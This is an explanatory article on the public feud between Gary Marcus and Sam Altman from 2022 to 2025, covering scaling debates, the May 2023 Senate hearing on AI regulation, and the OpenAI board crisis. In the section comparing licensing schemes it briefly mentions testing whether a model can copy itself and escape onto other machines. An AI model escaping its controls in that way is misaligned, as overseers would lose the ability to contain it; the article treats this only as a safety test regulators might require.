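# The Gary Marcus–Sam Altman feud, 2022 to 2025

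## Whether larger models lead to general intelligence: the quarrel of 2022 and 2023

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, have argued in public since 2022. They first disagreed about how far the technology behind ChatGPT can go. They have since also argued about how governments should regulate it, whether Altman is fit to be in charge of it, and how much of what he promises for it is hype.

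Marcus, born in 1970, came to AI through the study of children's grammar. For his doctorate at MIT, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, he studied why small children say "goed" instead of "went". Some researchers explained such errors with neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from examples. Marcus thought the children were applying a rule, "add -ed", to any verb. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued more generally that a theory of the mind needs rules and symbols as well as networks. He is now professor emeritus at New York University. Uber bought his machine-learning start-up, Geometric Intelligence, in 2016, and in 2019 he founded the robotics company Robust.AI with Rodney Brooks. That same year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, a book about how the field might change direction.

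Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity, according to the host who introduced him in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). The lab did not yet plan to build language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalled about fourteen people looking at whiteboards, with strong convictions but no real plan of action, trying to get software to play video games.

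### Language models, scaling and compositionality

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a passage, it produces a likely continuation. Predicting the next word well can require grammar, facts and something like reasoning, and Marcus and Altman disagree about how much reasoning is involved. Marcus and Davis once gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, an unfinished story in which you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, try to sniff it but have a cold, and are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it and die. The continuation is fluent and suits the kind of story in which people sniff their drinks, but adding grape juice to cranberry juice doesn't make it poisonous.

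Scaling means improving a language model by using a bigger network, more text and more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported "scaling laws" for language models. They found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as the models and their training data grew, and that each doubling cut the error by about the same small fraction. A company that trusts this curve can use it to estimate how well the next model will predict text before paying for it, but not to predict which new abilities will come with the lower error.

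Compositionality, the other idea needed to follow the quarrel, is the understanding of a whole from its parts and the way they fit together. The phrases "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words, so a system that registered only which words occur would treat them as identical. To tell them apart, it has to match each color to the right cube and work out which cube is on top. Someone who can do this for cubes can also understand "a giraffe on a teapot" without ever having seen one. Marcus likes to compare this to algebra. If x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x is 14, and the same rule works for every other value of y, including values nobody has tried. He doubts that a network learning from examples acquires rules that general.

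### The essay of March 2022

Marcus made his case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay published in the magazine *Nautilus* on 10 March 2022. Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, is the method behind all of OpenAI's main models. In much of the essay, Marcus argues against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, who had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Marcus wrote that deep learning had still not replaced a single radiologist.

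The list of six claims that people now associate with the essay comes from *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, where Marcus summarized the essay in November 2023. The original describes both hallucination and compositionality without using either word. The list below includes the evidence Marcus gave in 2022 and what we should expect if each claim is true.

1. Scale is not everything. What improves with size is the prediction of words, and Marcus denied that this amounts to comprehension. He cited DeepMind's research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. One should therefore expect a lopsided record, with some scores climbing as models grow and others hardly moving.
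2. Nobody has a serious solution to compositionality. Bigger models should go on muddling how the parts of a sentence or a scene relate, above all in combinations that are rare in their training data.
3. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, are not going away. An OpenAI system of the time had produced the news that some experts recommend eating a sock after meditation. Its successors should keep inventing things too.
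4. Reliability will remain a problem. Deep learning works well close to its examples and badly far from them; a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. Uses in which one error can kill should lag well behind uses like photo tagging, where errors are cheap.
5. Misinformation and factuality are unsolved, and a solution is unlikely soon. This overlaps a good deal with the third claim. "Soon" is the only deadline on the list, and it is a vague one.
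6. Large language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the field needs a new paradigm. Whatever system does get there should contain something important besides a language model.

Marcus proposed that the missing element was symbols, meaning explicit codes for things, together with rules that operate on them, as in ordinary software. He wanted to combine symbols with neural networks, an approach now usually called neurosymbolic AI. He argued that much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, that symbolic programs do arithmetic dependably, and that engineers have trouble seeing why a network produced the answer it did. His main example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, an old game that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorising the layout doesn't help. A purely symbolic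 program beat the best deep-learning entry by 3 to 1.

One game is weak support for such a general thesis. Marcus's other examples are better engineering, but they are weaker evidence against his opponents. He counted DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a classical search through possible moves. That is reasonable, but AlphaGo was also deep learning's most famous success, and the more broadly one defines a hybrid, the less the sixth claim rules out.

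The six claims are about what a method will fail to deliver however much it improves, so one can accept them all and still expect each model to be far better than the last. In a later post, Marcus compared this to a field chasing ladders to the moon, where every ladder may be longer than the one before. But the title does suggest that progress will stop, and so does a passage in the Nautilus essay where Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be approaching a point of diminishing returns. He has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he granted "immense progress" and said he would slightly soften the title. That seems right, but readers in 2022 had reason to think he was forecasting a halt.

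### The case for scale

In his writing from the time, Altman argues less than one might expect and mostly extrapolates from what the latest system does. His essay "Moore's Law for Everything" had forecast, in Marcus's summary, that thinking computers able to read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years off. On 6 April 2022, when OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, Altman wrote on his blog that the program appeared to "understand" concepts, and the sophisticated relations between them, on several levels. The quotation marks around "understand" are his. This was a claim about compositionality, which Marcus had called an open problem four weeks earlier. Altman went on to imagine an "AI office worker" that would take requests in natural language as a person does. In February 2023 OpenAI published a plan for AGI, which it defined as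 "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and expected to speed up the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge.

Altman explained the reasoning behind this confidence most clearly in a February 2025 post, where he proposed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a logarithmic curve, increasing spending from 1 unit to 10 buys the same improvement as increasing it from 10 to 100. The gains never run out, but each costs ten times as much as the one before. Marcus could call this diminishing returns. Altman argues in the same post that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows so steeply that the spending stays worthwhile. The main dispute is whether the curve measures intelligence or only skill at the things people have thought to measure, since its shape is hardly contested.

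Scott Alexander, a blogger with no stake in OpenAI's case, argued that silly mistakes don't show that a model lacks some essential component of intelligence. For *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, he asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. Alexander argued that nobody concludes from such mistakes that a five-year-old lacks a part of the mind that adults have; she runs the same processes less well. A test on one child is more an illustration than an experiment, but the logic is good, and it weakens examples like the cranberry juice. It does not establish that making the model larger would provide whatever GPT-3 lacked. Deep learning's record of proving doubters wrong does not establish that either, a point that AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* makes about the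 field in general.

### The jibes

Marcus's Nautilus essay named Altman, calling him OpenAI's "charismatic CEO" and describing "Moore's Law for Everything" as a triumphant blog post. Altman answered on Twitter in April 2022, about a month after the essay and shortly after the launch of DALL-E 2. His tweet is remembered for the phrase "mediocre deep learning skeptic", which Marcus quotes as a description of himself in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*. Marcus's posts about the episode reproduce the tweet as a picture. As evidence that he was the target, Marcus cites the artwork, which he says imitated the illustration on his essay. That makes him the likely target but does not establish that Altman used his name.

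Others joined in. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had DALL-E 2 make a picture of the essay's title, but the program garbled the title, which Marcus says still amuses him. On 7 May Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, posted a joke on Facebook about walls. Marcus says thousands of people ridiculed him that spring. Little of this was argument, but it helps explain why he later kept such careful track of who had been right.

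### GPT-4 and the trouble with benchmarks

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after Marcus's essay, and his critics routinely cited it in reply. One reader of his newsletter argued that if deep learning had hit a wall in 2022, a model so much better than GPT-3 could not have come out a year later. The reader found the claim that deep learning was "approaching a wall" easier to defend but rather weak, since Marcus had not said how far off the wall was.

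Marcus conceded that GPT-4 was "surely better". He wrote that people were coming to see that higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, are not the same as foundational progress. When a reader pressed him, he replied that the models had "more memorized items to rely on" and no robust solution to any of the problems he had listed.

GPT-4 does refute the suggestion that returns were already running out in 2022. It does not refute the claims about hallucination and reliability, since even its admirers were telling each other to check its answers. The reply about benchmarks is harder to assess. Marcus had himself relied on test results in the essay when they supported him, citing the DeepMind measures that faltered and the NetHack score. It is reasonable to treat failures and successes differently, because a system that fails an easy test plainly lacks something,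 while one that passes may have seen the answers in training. But a critic who does this should say what would count as success, and the phrase "foundational progress" does not define it. This question became much more pressing with the models of 2025 and 2026 than it had been with GPT-4.

### What Altman said at Cambridge

On 16 November 2023 Marcus announced his "sweetest vindication". Altman had recently been in Cambridge to accept the Hawking Fellowship on behalf of his team, and a student had asked whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. Marcus posted an excerpt from the answer under the headline asking whether Altman had gone "full Gary Marcus", and added that he couldn't have put it better himself. (Altman spent that day at the APEC CEO Summit, as Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, reported; OpenAI's board dismissed him the next.)

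The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* gives the answer at more length. "I think we need another breakthrough," Altman said. He added that OpenAI could, should and would push language models "quite a lot" further, because the peak of the current hill "is still pretty far away". He said everything else might emerge if the models were pushed extremely far, but he did not think it would within reason. In his view, a system that cannot discover new physics is not a superintelligence, and training a model to clone human text would not produce a system that can. The open problem was what to add to a language model.

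The two men now nearly agreed on the sixth claim, but they still disagreed about what to do. Marcus ended his post by urging the field to stop climbing the hill it was on as soon as possible, while Altman meant to keep climbing and also look for the extra breakthrough. Altman did not endorse symbols or name any other missing ingredient. LeCun took Altman's remarks to mean that scaling up this kind of language model gives diminishing returns, and he still wanted deep learning as the foundation. Readers also quoted back at Marcus passages that were further from his view, including Altman's comment to the students that GPT-4 had "novel understanding" to some very weak degree. As one reader complained, the question had been about AGI, but Altman's answer shifted to superintelligence, which is a higher bar.

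When commenters pressed him on all this, Marcus retreated a little, writing that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus, but this is a big change". Even the change is less certain than he made it sound, because it requires Altman to have once believed that scale alone would be enough. Neither the DALL-E 2 post nor the lines Marcus quotes from "Moore's Law for Everything" go that far. They show that Altman was very confident about where the technology was heading and had made fun of somebody for doubting it. Altman also stayed enthusiastic about scaling afterwards. In September 2024 he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", a line that Lockwood picks out in *The Intelligence Age*.

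Altman has since said that AI passes the test he set at Cambridge. In a later speech, which Digital Watch Observatory's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises, he described systems that had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to generating new results in theoretical physics. He credits more than size for the improvement. In September 2025 he thanked two OpenAI researchers for the initial ideas behind what he called "the reasoning breakthrough". Whether that was the new paradigm Marcus had asked for or a further advance in language models depends on how broadly one defines a language model.

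## How AI should be regulated: the 2023 Senate hearing and "Taming Silicon Valley"

On 16 May 2023, six months before his answer at Cambridge, Altman sat next to Marcus at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and the two agreed about most of what the senators asked. They testified under oath, along with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. ChatGPT had been out for about half a year. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read in a clone of his voice. Altman told the senators that government intervention would be critical. Richard Durbin of Illinois said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

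The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains much less of a quarrel than the previous year's tweets would suggest. Marcus did criticize OpenAI in his opening statement, saying that the big companies' preferred plan boiled down to "Trust us", and that OpenAI, which had once promised to work free of any need for financial return, was now largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company. After the opening statements, though, Marcus mostly built on what Altman said.

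### Three rules each

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked every witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would adopt if they were "queen or king for a day". Montgomery wanted transparency and a legal definition of the riskiest uses. Marcus and Altman answered as follows.

| | Marcus | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | A safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines | A new agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke a license |
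| Second rule | A nimble agency that monitors products before and after release and can call them back | Safety standards, with specific tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment |
| Third rule | Money for research on AI safety, including AI that can reason about what it is doing | Independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency |

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. "I love my current job," Altman said, and offered to recommend other people. (He also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, an answer that came up again in the later argument about his candor.)

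The two lists overlap a good deal. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether an agency should issue licenses for these tools and be able to revoke them, Altman said yes, and Marcus "absolutely" agreed that there should be an agency. Montgomery disagreed, since IBM preferred to have existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI. Marcus wanted both a Cabinet-level American agency and an international one. He argued that companies had reason to want the international agency, because training a large model is expensive and no company would want to train 190 versions for 190 countries. Altman asked to speak in support of him. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought America's hold over the supply of advanced chips would give it the leverage to set standards abroad.

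But Altman and Marcus meant different things by a license. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what kind of licensing scheme they had in mind, Altman said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. Marcus cited Auto-GPT, a product already on the internet, which outside programmers had built soon after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to other services. It could go online and work with source code with little supervision. He said it frightened him and that an external agency should seek reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

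### One model under both schemes

Suppose a company plans a model well beyond GPT-4 and wants to put it in a free app for 100 million people.

Under Altman's scheme, the company needs a license because its model will be above the threshold. He told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest threshold to write into law would be the amount of computing power used in training. He would rather use capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody can test them before the model is trained, so the agency would have to rely on computing power or a forecast when it decides whether a license is needed. Once it has the license, the company trains the model and runs the required tests, for example on whether the model can copy itself and escape onto other machines. Independent auditors check the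 results. If the model passes, the company can release it to as many people as it likes.

Under Marcus's scheme, a company could train a model without permission. Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, would also let it run small research trials after simple registration. Before launching an app, however, it would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine the case and could demand more data or further safeguards. They would ask about escape and biological weapons, but also about wrong advice on drug interactions and help for fraudsters. They might first limit the release to a million people; Marcus told the senators that a smaller release lets you find the problems and "close the barn doors before the horses leave". After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring the product and could recall it.

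A weaker model, no better than GPT-4, could give confident, wrong medical advice to 100 million people. It would fall below Altman's threshold and need no license, but Marcus's reviewers would hold it up. If the company kept a stronger model in the laboratory, Marcus's review would never start, even if somebody stole the model or it did damage from inside the company, because there would be no deployment. Altman's written testimony asked for licensing of "development and release", and a license for development would cover this case.

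Each scheme is therefore suited to the risk its author worried about. Marcus doubted that the current technology would become reliable, so he wanted a check on every product that reached a very large number of people. Altman expected much more powerful systems and wanted a check on those. A law could require both checks, and neither man said anything at the hearing that would rule this out. But Altman's threshold would cover almost no one but a handful of rich laboratories, while Marcus's review would apply to any company whose product became popular enough.

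### The pause, AGI and Altman's worst fear

The sharpest disagreement, at least nominally, was over an open letter from that spring that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it. When Josh Hawley of Missouri pressed him, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and that the moratorium he cared about was on deploying systems without good safety cases. He later agreed with Cory Booker of New Jersey that nobody was going to pause.

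Altman thought the letter was framed wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. He argued that the standards a model had to meet were what mattered, and asked what would happen when the six months were up. That is a fair objection to a pause of fixed length, but a weaker one to the pause Marcus said he wanted, which would end for each product when its maker had produced a convincing safety case.

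They were further apart on how near AGI was. Marcus said "we're not that close" and suggested perhaps 50 years. Altman gave no date. He told Hirono that it might take a long time, and said towards the end of the hearing that much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Someone who expects AGI in 50 years has little reason to build a licensing agency around it now, but Marcus still complained that the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk.

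At the hearing, Senator Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman replied with optimism about jobs. Marcus later said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited a reply. Altman said his worst fear was that the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

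Altman still had not mentioned extinction or described how the harm might come about. Later in the hearing, Marcus vouched for him instead of pointing this out. Marcus said, for the record, that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had except once before, and that Altman's sincerity about these fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television did not convey. Altman thanked him. Marcus's impression is decent evidence that Altman looked worried, but not of what Altman would support once a specific rule threatened to slow OpenAI down.

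### Regulatory capture

Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might slow American industry enough for China to get ahead, and it might burden small companies with duties that only a company like OpenAI could handle. Marcus said he fully agreed and added regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. His example was regulation for show, in which "nothing really happens" except that the paperwork keeps small companies out.

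Altman's testimony counts against the crude version of this suspicion, which is that he wanted licenses to shut out competitors. He said repeatedly that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers needed room. In his written answers of June 2023, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he again listed the burden on smaller firms among the unsolved problems of licensing.

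Companies can also capture a regulator without plotting to, because they know more than it does. Kennedy asked Altman for a list of safety tests, and OpenAI sent him the document it had published about its own testing of GPT-4. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that even if ten new agencies were created, the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists. Marcus's scheme is also vulnerable to capture. Clinical trials are so expensive that large companies dominate the business of bringing drugs to market, and a safety review modeled on those trials could easily keep out small AI firms, the outcome he feared from regulation.

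Hawley, who thought agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, proposed letting people sue the companies instead. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't sue already. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought they were too slow, since a case can take a decade. He also thought they were poorly suited to harms like mass misinformation, where no single false statement does much damage. In their written answers, Altman and Marcus both supported a new law on liability. Altman proposed dividing responsibility among the AI company, the businesses that build on its models and the users. Marcus put more of it on the company, including for harm done indirectly when others use its tools to mass-produce falsehoods.

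### "Taming Silicon Valley"

Marcus expanded his testimony into a book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published in September 2024. In it, he lists a dozen immediate threats from generative AI, describes how technology companies influence public opinion and government policy, and sets out what citizens should insist on. These demands include rights over one's data, privacy, transparency, liability, better public understanding of AI, independent oversight before and after release, a national agency, international governance, and research into more trustworthy kinds of AI.

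Most of these were in his replies to the senators, where Marcus wanted companies to train on copyrighted work only if the owner had opted in: "If you train on it, you buy a license to it." Systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose access to copyrighted material after a transition of perhaps three years. He also wanted watermarks so that investigators could trace harmful output to its maker, and inspections of training data at the companies' expense. The book differs mainly in emphasis. At the hearing, Marcus listed capture as one of several perils, but the companies' political power is a large part of the book's argument. He appeals to the public because a better-designed agency won't help if the companies can talk legislators out of acting.

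That diagnosis has held up better than some of the remedies, such as the rule on copyright. OpenAI or Google can afford to license millions of works, and a start-up probably can't, so a rule meant to restrain the big companies could leave them with fewer rivals. Marcus may accept that drawback for the sake of justice to artists, which he calls a moral choice, but he especially should weigh it. Altman took nearly the opposite view of training. He told the Senate that creators deserve control over how others use their work, but wrote a month later that public policy should not restrict anyone's ability to learn from a work.

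### What OpenAI did about regulation afterwards

OpenAI had begun lobbying over the European Union's AI Act before the hearing. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which *Time* magazine published in June 2023, the company argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and to test the most powerful ones. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the code of practice that accompanies those requirements.

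The European lobbying fits what Altman told Hirono quite well, though people often cite it as proof that he was insincere in Washington. He wanted licenses for future systems and light rules for present ones. The senators were mostly asking about present systems and may have heard a broader offer than he was making.

OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The bill did not require a license, the most burdensome of Altman's three rules, but it contained a good part of the other two. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it could slow innovation and drive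 engineers out of the state, and that rules for the most advanced models should come from the federal government. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Kwon's argument for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, since Altman had put his proposals to Congress. Altman returned to Congress on 8 May 2025 to appear before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose members Fortune (2025) described as largely friendly and deferential. The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I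 don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

In 2023, when Durbin said he was unhappy with the results of leaving online platforms alone, Altman replied, "Me, either." In 2025, Altman asked for "an approach like the internet", which he said had led the country to flourish.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described "Altman's pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation" in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The claim that Altman opposed all meaningful regulation goes too far. Cruz's question was loaded. When Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good". He also accepted Amy Klobuchar's suggestion that rules should depend on risk, and he wanted much stricter protection for children than for adults.

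The charge is right about prior approval, though. An agency that licenses models and makes them pass tests before deployment is a prior approval process. Altman had supported licensing for "future generations" of models more capable than those already shown to be safe. By May 2025 OpenAI had released several models more capable than GPT-4, so he could hardly say it was too early for licensing, and he gave other reasons instead. He said that America's lead over China was not large, and that limits on training data or on building infrastructure could end it. He also said that Europeans already had to wait for new products because of their approval process. He told Schatz that as he had "learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far.

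The first of these reasons was not new, since Altman had given Welch the same warning about China in 2023 and still asked for an agency. The delays in Europe show only that users were inconvenienced, and a safety review is meant to cause some delay. The third reason may well be sincere, but it is too vague to test. The change also suited OpenAI commercially and matched the mood in Washington, where Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden and was removing what he regarded as barriers to AI. Altman's support for licensing therefore looks like a position he held while it had few drawbacks for him, though none of this proves that he was pretending in 2023.

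On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman returned to the idea of a threshold, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. Altman had told Kennedy he would do something similar as king for a day, except that he then wanted an agency that could revoke a company's license.

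## Whether Altman can be trusted: the board crisis and after

Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity at the Senate hearing of May 2023. The board crisis came that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within five days. By December, Marcus was writing that Altman had told the same senators only half the truth about his finances.

### A board with the power to fire him

When OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, it set up a company, controlled by the original nonprofit's board, that could take investment and pay investors a limited profit. The directors' job was to protect the mission of benefiting all humanity, even if investors lost money. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed at least $13 billion. Altman had no shares and used to cite the board as a safeguard against himself. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*,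 quotes him telling Bloomberg that summer, "No one person should be trusted here." He added that the board could fire him and that this was important.

The board then had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora), Tasha McCauley (an entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University).

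- **17 November 2023.** Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was firing him. The company announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
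- **18–19 November.** Investors pressed for Altman's return. He told them he wanted a new board.
- **20 November.** About 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, backed Altman and threatened to leave. Sutskever signed their letter.
- **21 November.** OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, though neither got his board seat back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became chairman.
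- **8 December.** A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.
- **8 March 2024.** OpenAI published a summary of the review, and Altman rejoined the board.

The old board gave no example of what Altman had been less than candid about. OpenAI declined to answer questions about this, according to O'Brien (2023) in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, and people offered their own theories.

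### Marcus on governance

Marcus made his first argument on 19 November, before anyone knew how the crisis would end, and it did not depend on what Altman had done. The board was supposed to look out for humanity, and everything the company did was meant to serve the nonprofit. But when the directors used their main power, the employees and investors of the "nominally subordinate" company tried to reverse the decision. If they could do that, the board could protect the mission only when employees and investors had nothing to lose by it. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," Marcus wrote, and he said he felt sick to his stomach.

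Mollman also quotes an analysis by Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that Marcus had shared. Kahn argued that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by relying on it for most of its cash and computing power, though Microsoft had no formal control. The staff had similar power over OpenAI because a nonprofit can't make anyone stay.

The directors may have handled Altman's firing badly. WilmerHale found that they acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they did not expect to destabilize the company. A board with its evidence in order and a permanent successor ready might have kept Altman from returning. But advance warning would have given his supporters time to organize.

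Taylor's later testimony supports Marcus. According to a TechCrunch report retold in AIChief's *Sam Altman*, Taylor said Altman was rehired because OpenAI would not have survived as a business without him, since most of the staff planned to leave with him. Altman testified that he returned only on condition that the old board leave. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes him as wanting a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me." His wish is understandable after being fired, but the board was meant to be able to oppose him if necessary.

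### Marcus on character

In early December Marcus added a second argument, that the board meant what it said. Popular theories attributed Altman's firing to D'Angelo's conflict of interest or to a palace coup by incompetent directors. Marcus preferred the theory, which he jokingly called "really dopey", that the directors were worried about Altman's candor because he had not been candid.

He inferred this partly from the terms of Altman's return. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation. Marcus doubted that an innocent man would have conceded so much. The inference is weak, because Altman wanted his job back and needed the old directors' agreement to get it. That gave him a reason to give up his board seat whether or not he had lied, and an innocent man might welcome an investigation. Altman also did fairly well in the deal, since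 three of the four directors who had fired him left. Marcus acknowledged that Altman "could be innocent of the charges."

Altman's answer in the Senate is better evidence. When Senator Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." He had no direct equity, but he had a stake in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, which had a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI described his indirect interest as a "small investment." Marcus guessed that it was worth at least many tens of millions of dollars, when employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Both could be right, because $50 million would be about 0.06% of the company.

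In May 2026, Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk, questioned Altman under oath and said he had not told the Senate about the Y Combinator stake. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," Altman said, but he thought people understood what it meant to be a passive owner of many venture funds. Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Altman's 2023 answer, which he volunteered, was accurate about shares but gave the impression that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's success. That was a fairly small failure of candor, and it doesn't prove that he meant to deceive anybody.

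Marcus also pointed to a new WIRED report that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million worth of chips from Rain, a start-up in which Altman had invested. The deal gave Altman a conflict of interest, but he was dishonest only if he hid it from people who were entitled to know, and Marcus did not show that he had. Marcus wrote that Altman should have told the senators about the deal if he was already working on it in May.

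What the board knew about Altman's investments matters more. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that December that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and followed a process for handling conflicts. The *Wall Street Journal* later contradicted this, at least for the old board. It reported that the directors knew too little about his investments to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals, according to a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026). If that report is right, Rain is stronger evidence against Altman than Marcus could show at the time.

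The best evidence in Altman's favor in 2023 was his staff's support. Marcus discounted it because the employees were about to sell stock, and Altman's departure threatened the sale. Their support deserves less weight for that reason, but it shouldn't be ignored, because unlike most outside critics, they knew Altman. Still, few of them could have known what he had told the directors, and signing the staff letter did not always mean confidence in him. Sutskever later testified that he had signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

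### The outside review

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." This confirms the narrow form of Marcus's claim, that the directors were sincere, but not that they were right about Altman. The firm found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and concluded that they had acted within their discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

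It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. This finding did not cover the board's complaint about what Altman had told the directors, though people often read it as clearing him of dishonesty. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain why the board had lost trust in him. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders could not judge for themselves whether Altman had misled the board.

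### The disclosures of May 2024

Two months later the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten the equity of departing employees who would not agree to refrain from criticizing it. Altman apologized and said he had not known. Marcus, in *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?*, replied that Altman had signed off on the incorporation papers that made the clauses possible. His signature shows that he had the chance to know about them but doesn't prove that he did. Either way, because the clauses gave former employees a reason not to criticize OpenAI, their silence was not evidence in his favor.

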